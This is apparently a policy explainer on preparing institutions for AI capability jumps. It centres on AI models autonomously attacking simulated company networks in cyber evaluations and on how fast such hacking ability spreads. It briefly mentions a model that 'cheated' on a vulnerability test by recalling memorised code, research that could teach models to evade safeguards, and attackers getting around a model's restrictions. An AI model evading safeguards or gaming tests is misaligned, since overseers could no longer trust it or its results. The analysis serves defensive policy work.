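# Preparing institutions for sudden jumps in AI capability: early engagement or advance planning

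## What is the choice between early engagement and advance planning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes gain an important ability sooner than governments, regulators, companies and universities expected. These institutions then have to adjust quickly, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how they should prepare. Some want institutions to work with the newest models as early as possible. Others would rely more on advance plans, and a third group would wait to adopt specific measures until an institution knows what it faces.

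A bank supervisor, the public authority that watches over the safety of banks, makes a useful case. Suppose its staff learn that a new model can find flaws in software, and write the code to exploit them, far better than any earlier model. The banks in its care run on software that has piled up over decades, and many of them buy from the same few suppliers. Repairs will take months. What should the supervisor have done a year earlier? (Banks met a version of this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview arrived and only some institutions had access to it.)

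The news in this example is a *capability jump*, a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that date. For example, an ability that the trend put three years away would be a jump if it arrived this spring. Progress that arrives on schedule is not a jump, however large it is. People disagree about how often jumps occur, but the supervisor's difficulty does not depend entirely on the answer, because even a gain that was on trend will surprise an office where nobody was following the trend.

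### Three ways to prepare

*Early engagement* means preparing by using, testing and experimenting with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, as soon as they exist and before release where possible. A supervisor taking this approach would have spent the year trying each new model on copies of real banking software. Its staff would have counted the flaws the model found and timed the banks' repairs. They would also know people at the AI developers, and might have heard about the new model some weeks before the public did. This approach requires skilled staff, who are scarce, and the year's evidence would come from models weaker than the one that finally causes the trouble.

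*Advance planning* means deciding before a jump who will do what, with which powers and resources. Here the supervisor would have settled who may order a bank to take a payment service offline, which systems the banks repair first, and who pays for outside engineers. It would also have checked whether it had the legal powers it needed, and asked the legislature for any it lacked. It could do all of this without access to a model, but some of it requires a guess about the kind of trouble that is coming, and a plan for the wrong trouble can do harm if people stick to it.

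*Responding as jumps occur* means committing to no specific measure until somebody has observed a jump. The supervisor would keep its ordinary staff and budget until then, and would find out what the new model can do before choosing a measure. A supervisor that waits spends nothing on jumps that never come and can base its measures on what it finds, so waiting is not negligent in itself.

Institutions can combine early engagement and advance planning. A plan can instruct staff to test every new model, and a test can show that a plan is unrealistic. An office with unlimited money would do both and still have to improvise when a jump came. The choice arises because the same dozen technically competent people would have to run the experiments, write the plan and respond to the jump.

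Institutions also differ in access and powers, so they do not all face the same choice. A developer has a new model before anyone else and can delay or restrict its release, but it cannot repair a bank's software. A government can legislate and spend, though usually slowly, and it sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. A regulator has whatever powers its statute gives it over the firms it oversees. Our bank supervisor can order a bank to fix a system, but it usually can't control when an AI company releases a model. Organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, universities and banks, control little beyond their own systems, and most get access to a new model only when the public does.

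A capable institution needs more than formal powers. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay on joining the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Caleb Watney lists the requirements as legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to carry out plans. Lack of money need not be the main obstacle. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI models, could execute the administration's AI Action Plan with about $84 million a year. Watney blames the delay largely on inertia, other priorities and low political salience.

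### Warning time, lead time and the adaptation window

Much of the disagreement comes down to timing, and three intervals help to keep it straight.

*Warning time* is the period between the first usable sign of a jump and the first serious harm that the jump could cause. A sign is usable if an institution can act on it. A chart showing software skills rising year after year does not qualify, because a supervisor cannot order a bank to close a system based on it.

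*Lead time* is the time that a response needs from decision to effect. If the supervisor orders repairs today and the banks finish them in nine months, the lead time is nine months. Deliberation comes on top of that. Responding as jumps occur therefore works only when

warning time ≥ time to decide + lead time.

If the warning time is four months, the supervisor needs one month to decide and the repairs take nine, the response arrives six months late. For it to arrive on time, the supervisor would have to start deciding on the repairs six months before the first warning sign.

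Early engagement can lengthen the warning time, because testing new models can reveal the first usable sign sooner. Advance planning lets institutions make decisions before a crisis, and it can also shorten the lead time, for instance when the contracts with repair firms are already in place. Either approach might close a six-month gap between warning time and lead time.

The *adaptation window* is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. For software flaws, defenders could use this time to repair their systems before most attackers have an equally good tool. The window opens on the same date for everyone, but an institution's warning time depends on when it learns of the capability. A supervisor with access before release may get its first sign close to the day the window opens, while one that reads about the model in a newspaper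 may already have lost half the window. Serious harm can come before the window closes if someone steals the model or the developer's own use of it goes wrong.

Institutions can try to gain more time to prepare. Watney proposes a "frontier capabilities observatory" that would use enormous amounts of computing power, under careful controls, to find out how far today's strongest models can go on dangerous tasks. Presumably, many people will later be able to afford computing that costs a fortune this year, so an expensive test now gives an early view of ordinary use.

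### Older versions of the choice

This question predates AI. The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, discussed it in relation to nuclear weapons, automation and deliberate climate control in *Can We Survive Technology?* (Fortune, June 1955). He argued that industrial societies had absorbed faster technology for a century and a half by spreading its effects over larger areas, and that the earth had no larger areas left. In nuclear weaponry, he argued, even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He added in *Defense in Atomic War* that having a counter to each of an enemy's fifty tricks is not enough unless each counter is ready almost as soon as the trick appears.

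He then rejected the grand solutions. A ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together, and because only a worldwide authority could enforce it. By the time such an authority existed, the world would have solved the underlying problem anyway. Abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion against war after 1918 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought it unreasonable to ask for "a complete recipe" in advance, since most first guesses about how technology changes society had proved wrong. His own essay illustrates this, predicting that energy might become as free as unmetered air within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably arrive over the same period.

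Von Neumann favored more than improvisation. He also wanted people to think beyond the present forms of their problems to those of later decades, and he thought new political forms and procedures were necessary. But he does not address how a long sequence of small decisions could handle a weapon that settles a war before anyone can counter it, since such a weapon leaves no time for the sequence.

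Watney rejects a master plan for AI because opinion keeps changing. Watney reports that two or three years earlier, the consensus among AI safety researchers was to include their own research in models' training data. The emerging view is now the opposite, because that research can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. Yet Watney also wants finished proposals "on the shelf", down to the legislative language, because large policy changes come in bursts, as when the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The nuclear powers took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, and Watney doubts there will be as much time with AI.

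The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he says that society can control a technology in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Marvin Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but change is hard because so many other technologies have developed around the car.

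Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can also undo the harm quickly. The same advice tells a society to keep its options open, which Collingridge admitted has drawbacks. Croy objects that deciding how much flexibility is worthwhile requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can have. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy adds that when time is short, it can be equally reasonable to proceed in a less flexible way.

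The objection seems right about the kind of flexibility that recommends keeping every option open whatever the drawbacks, but it is weaker against the dilemma itself. Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that prediction comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. An AI model that breaks into banks looks more like the electric car, because supervisors have long experience of people hacking banks, though they don't know when the model's attacks will happen or on what scale. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge, that knowledge of a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even without working knowledge of the particular technology.

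In response to the dilemma, institutions that engage early try to learn a technology's effects while it is still easy to control, whereas those that plan in advance try to keep it easy to control until its effects are known. Testing will not supply all of this knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's point that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. For example, a supervisor's laboratory can measure how many flaws a model finds, but not what thousands of criminals will do with the model.

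The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky framed the choice differently, as one between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation tries to predict and prevent dangers. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (*Searching for Safety*, 1988, as reprinted by Reason, 2007). Forbidding the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, and an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience. Wildavsky strongly preferred resilience. According to the review by James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky would favor anticipation only where people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. Otherwise, prevention may do more harm than good and deprive society of benefits it would have found by trial and error.

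Short bases part of his case on a "rule of sacrifice": the whole stays safe only if its parts take risks, because it cannot adapt if they never face danger. Backups and competition spread those risks, but only if the parts fail independently. Short calls this condition critical, and it certainly is for the bank supervisor, because banks that share a supplier share its flaws, and a model that finds one of those flaws has a way into all of them at once.

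Short also argues that much of the improvement in public health came from extensive monitoring, which might never have happened without governments more inclined to anticipate than Wildavsky would like. Short further objects that a gain in safety for society as a whole is little comfort to the people injured by other people's errors. In the days after the breakdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to American Scientist, that the accident refuted his thesis that "no risk" is the highest risk of all. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, a society must anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

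Wildavsky's distinction between anticipation and resilience does not exactly match the approaches to AI. Early engagement resembles his advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" to build resilience. Advance planning can be either: a plan to forbid one kind of model is anticipation, while a plan that pays for backup systems and rehearses their use makes banks more resilient. Responding to jumps as they occur depends on resilience that somebody has already built, so his preference for resilience is not a reason for an institution to skip both preparation and practice.

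### What the choice turns on

By the inequality above, an institution can wait if its responses are quick compared with its warning time, but the supervisor with nine months of repairs probably cannot. The case for acting early is also stronger when the harm is harder to undo. For example, a bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but it cannot recall customer records once thieves have published them.

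Early engagement is most useful when lessons from today's models still apply to the next ones. If a new model attacks software in ways that earlier models didn't, a year of experiments may have taught a bank supervisor to prepare for the wrong attacks. Advance planning depends less on the details of any model and more on whether the planners anticipate the right kind of emergency. Both cost money that the supervisor could have spent on ordinary bank failures, so whether either is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a jump is.

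Lack of access can limit an institution's choice. A small regulator that no developer will give pre-release access cannot engage early with a new model, though it can still experiment with models already on sale. In the months before release, which matter most, it must plan, wait, or persuade an institution with access to share its findings.

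## Do AI capabilities jump, and can a jump be seen coming?

People who disagree about how often AI capabilities jump are often talking about different events, because "jump" has at least three meanings.

A *trend break*, which is a capability jump in the strict sense, occurs when a measured ability rises well above the line through earlier measurements. A *threshold crossing* occurs when an ability improves at its usual pace until it is good enough for some practical purpose, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. The consequences can arrive within weeks, even though the measurements show nothing unusual. A *disclosure* occurs when a developer reveals an ability that its AI has had for some time.

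A bank supervisor reading the news could not easily distinguish a threshold crossing, a trend break and a disclosure, but they call for different precautions. Its staff might have seen a threshold crossing coming if they had followed the measurements, whereas a trend break would have surprised them too. A disclosure surprises only people outside the developer, so better access helps more than better forecasting.

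### Measuring a trend break

AI Impacts, in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, measures trend breaks in years. The group, which studies past technologies for clues about AI, works out how long the earlier trend would have taken to deliver the new gain, then subtracts the time that actually passed:

discontinuity = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that passed.

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now stands at 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

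AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls those of at least ten years substantial and those of at least a hundred large. It calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Across 37 technological trends, the group found ten events that were both large and robust. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so this result doesn't estimate how common such events are.

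By this standard the AI gains of 2026 were tiny, since they amounted to months. But an institution has to compare those months with its own lead time. A supervisor that expects an ability in ten months and needs nine for repairs has a month to spare. If the ability arrives seven months early, the repairs finish six months after it does.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and compared each model with the straight line that the index had followed since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, in the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were therefore probably ahead of trend,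 but their intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is somewhat uncertain.

Some observers saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because some published tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before the model was finished, that scored about as well as GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left no room to show a gap. The gap appeared on newer tests such as ExploitBench, where a model receives a description of a known flaw in a browser component and earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains on the way to running arbitrary code.

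These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported far more flaws, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. The best evidence for a trend break in April 2026 is therefore about exploiting known flaws, and a supervisor worried about undiscovered flaws in old banking software would not have good grounds to apply the seven months to that problem.

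The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, measured the change in a different unit, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability threshold of 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

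In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon for such tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded what either estimate predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. It later counted their gains among the largest in cyber capability since it began testing.

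Horizons are rough measures. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the tests could not measure the limit of its ability. The evidence for the earlier acceleration is stronger, because leaving out any single model moves the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also used data from the non-profit METR to calculate a doubling time for software engineering, which was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

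Progress looks steadier on broader measures. Epoch's general index, which combines many kinds of tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's version of the index did show a break. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models, or about five months ahead. But it put Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, only one point above the line.

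A large gain in hacking ability can thus occur while general progress stays close to trend. AISI's view, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Both can be true if modest general gains sometimes produce large gains in a particular skill. In that case, an institution can use a general index to predict that hacking ability will improve, but not by how much.

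### When steady progress produces sudden results

Researchers argued about whether AI abilities appear suddenly long before any model could take over a company's network. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply.

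Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produced much of this steepness. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a model can get better at individual digits for a long time without earning any credit. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

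This helps forecasters, but sudden results are still real, because partial success is worth nothing in many practical tasks. For example, a burglar who has to open five locks gains nothing by opening four.

Hacking a network often requires many steps to succeed in a row. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². At 90% per step, that is about 3%. At 95% it is about 19%, at 98% about 52%, and at 99% about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, but a gain of nine percentage points on each step can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

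AISI has a real test of this length, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. The completion rate doubled between versions of the same model, so an institution that waits for a newly named model can miss a large change.

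The arithmetic above does not quite fit this network. If steps were independent and equally hard, and an attempt ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about two attempts in ten, yet Opus 4.6 finished none. With only ten attempts, that could be bad luck, or a few steps could be much harder than the rest. In the second case, a model that learns to pass one of those steps may suddenly get much further.

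Even so, the step count gave a warning that the completion rate did not. No model captured the whole network before Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. A supervisor could likewise track how far each new model gets through an attack on a copy of a bank's systems. It should interpret the results cautiously, since The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

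Scores rose even more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles), which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would count the effect of changing the harness as progress by the model.

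The rise to 62.7% would not count as a robust break from trend. The two earlier scores, from March and July, just meet the minimum AI Impacts requires to measure a departure, but two points four months apart hardly establish a trend. New tests often have this problem. Epoch's general index, which has a longer history, stayed close to its usual slope.

The most abrupt result so far came in December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models captured the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

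A change from never to always on a single task, such as breaking into one network, may not be a break in the trend, because a model that can find a way in once can probably do it again. Results across many tasks are more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These are still large gains between one model and the next, but a bank would draw a different conclusion from them than from a leap from 0% to 100%.

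Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. The centre's deputy technology chief noted, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

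### Abilities that outsiders learn about late

Anthropic saw Mythos Preview develop over successive checkpoints, while most of the world learned of it on 7 April 2026. Some of the surprise that day came from the model's abilities and some from the announcement, and outsiders had no good way to tell how much came from each.

The delay between a model's first internal use and its public release may be growing. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never go on sale. Public authorities and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what AI can do.

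This also distorts the public record, because charts of public models usually place each one at its release date. If a company holds a model back for six months longer than usual, the chart will look flat for half a year and then rise steeply, even if progress inside the company was steady. A supervisor relying on the chart would be reassured during the flat period, when part of the adaptation window was already passing.

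Disclosure can also come well after release. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, but AISI published its Zero Energy result only in December. There had been some warning, because OpenAI had already placed the model in its own highest category of cyber risk. AISI added a concrete demonstration, which an institution can act on more easily than a developer's label.

### How good were the forecasts?

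The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects predictions about AI from experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

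| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

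Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

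One person selected these questions, and several concern benchmarks, on which AI has done unusually well. Forecasters made fewer mistakes about the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and they have been right so far, partly because adoption has been slow. Leaders of AI companies made the opposite error and expected advances too soon. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

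Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low test scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so models that score 4% on a test may be much closer to mastering it than they appear. Institutions can easily correct the second mistake, but the first is harder to avoid because hedging between two trends is reasonable when there is little evidence.

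Access to unreleased models did not make AISI's forecasts accurate either. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The faulty router setting explains some of this error, but probably not all of it. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that hacking ability exceeded AISI's forecasts in 2026 even though the institute kept raising them.

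Even a careful extrapolation could have been off by more than a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon on hacking tasks. Handling eight-hour tasks equally reliably would require a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. At AISI's November 2025 rate of 8 months per doubling, models would reach that level around the end of 2028. At the revised rate of 4.7 months, they would reach it in the summer of 2027. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's tasks of that length.

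The comparison makes the trend look a little worse than it should, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time and six long tasks are a small sample. But the two forecast dates are more than a year apart, entirely because of a revision AISI made within three months. A supervisor whose banks needed two years for a larger overhaul could have been comfortable in November and worried in February, even though no bank had changed its systems.

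Building harder tests also takes time. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would slightly more than double in that time. Testers who aim a new test at today's models can therefore expect it to be too easy by the time they finish, so they should aim at least one doubling ahead.

Future trends may be no easier to extrapolate. After the Zero Energy result, AISI said it had seen no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). According to Inc. Russia's summary of their November letter, AISI's leaders warned that using AI to develop new AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They also said that they do not know when this will happen or how strong the effect will be, and that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress.

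Given this record, a supervisor should treat the date a trend suggests as the middle of a wide range. It can then ask what would happen if the ability arrived a year early. If the banks could not finish their repairs in time, the supervisor can start working on that problem without a better forecast.

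## What does an institution gain from working with frontier models early?

The simplest reason for an institution to work with frontier models early is to try to find out quickly when an ability has arrived, since forecasts of AI can miss by a year. Supporters also claim that early engagement gives defenders a head start, trains staff to judge the next announcement, and shows which of the institution's own procedures will fail.

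### Noticing a jump sooner

When a new model comes out, an unprepared supervisor has to find people who can test it, build a test and work out what the result means. A supervisor that has tested every model for a year has already done most of this and can compare the new score with earlier ones. If last autumn's model found 4 of 40 known flaws and the new one finds 22, the staff know within days that something has changed, which they would struggle to tell from the new score alone.

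Early testing helps other institutions only if the testers share what they find. AISI's Zero Energy result came about three months after OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra, so a bank that relied on AISI for that warning would have waited that long.

### A head start before the ability spreads

A more ambitious claim is that institutions can use the adaptation window to make an ability less dangerous before most attackers have it. The argument starts from the falling cost of training, as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford a model of a given ability, from a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The developer with the largest budget therefore reaches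 a dangerous ability first, and has a more capable model by the time developers with moderate budgets reach that ability.

A simple formula shows how long the smaller developer waits. If training a model with the ability costs C at first, and the cost halves every h months, a developer with budget B can afford it after

wait = h × log₂(C ÷ B).

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training such a model halves every six months. A developer who can spend a quarter of the initial cost waits two halvings, or a year, and one who can spend a thousandth waits about ten, or five years. But if the first developer publishes its model for anyone to download, the second gets the ability after one year. The window can therefore close long before an ordinary criminal could afford to train such a model.

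In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments can hope to keep track of the most expensive models, because few companies can build them. But they can't hope to restrict access to a fixed level of ability for long, since it keeps getting cheaper and the controls would have to become more intrusive every year. Toner would rather treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare defences. For example, governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, or plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Many such measures don't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on adaptation, as a complement to measures that change the models.

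Toner admits that this may fail. The window could be too short, or several threats could arrive together. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would leave no window. Toner applies the argument only to people misusing AI, not to models that escape their developers' control.

### How long does the window last?

Researchers usually estimate the window from how far the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its users or ban them.

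In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared each open model with the closed model that scored about as well and counted the months between their releases. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

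It is less clear whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little.

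A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that trails by 4 to 7 months can handle tasks only about 35% to 55% as long. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a record for open-weight models but, according to The Decoder, still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

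These figures all describe gaps that have already closed, and the current gap may be longer or shorter. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. One result suggests that they caught up quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But this is one benchmark, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, was arguing that open ones are a concern.

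Models' memory of public code may also distort the comparison. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. It could not do this with a bank's private software. However, Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so we can't tell from this whether the true lag is longer or shorter.

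The window may also be shorter for two other reasons. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers also don't have to wait for an open model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the public version of GPT-5.5 restricts risky hacking requests. An attacker who got around those restrictions would have had a strong tool within weeks.

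Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that restricting access was already pointless. That was probably premature. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. The timing would fit a window of about six months, though one month of disclosures is weak evidence.

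Suppose a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an equally capable open model follows six months after the release. The window then lasts eight months. A bank supervisor that hears of the model a month before release has seven months left, while one that hears two months after release has four. Early engagement nearly doubles the usable time, but if repairs take nine months, both supervisors will be late. The one that heard earlier can still get more of the repairs done, if it has the banks start with the most dangerous flaws.

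### Learning to judge claims

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named another benefit in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), based on research spending by American manufacturers. A firm's *absorptive capacity* is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, so doing research helps a firm understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice what it is missing. It also can't easily gain the ability later by hiring, because outside experts don't know how the firm works.

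Cohen and Levinthal inferred absorptive capacity from how much firms spent on research, so their evidence bears only indirectly on a government office. But the idea applies readily to AI. A supervisor's staff who had run their own tests would know to ask whether the code had been in a model's training data. They would also ask which software connected the model to the test, because changing that software raised one puzzle score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

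Staff at the browser maker Mozilla got some of this practice by sorting through a large batch of machine-made reports before Mythos Preview, a stronger model, arrived. Working with Anthropic, Mozilla received reports of 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox in two weeks, and rated 14 of them high severity. Its staff helped Anthropic understand which findings to report as bugs, and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

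Some of what early users learn, such as tricks for phrasing requests to an old model, is worthless a year later, and institutions that start late never have to learn it. Knowledge of the institution's own systems and of how tests can mislead should last longer.

### Finding the procedures that break

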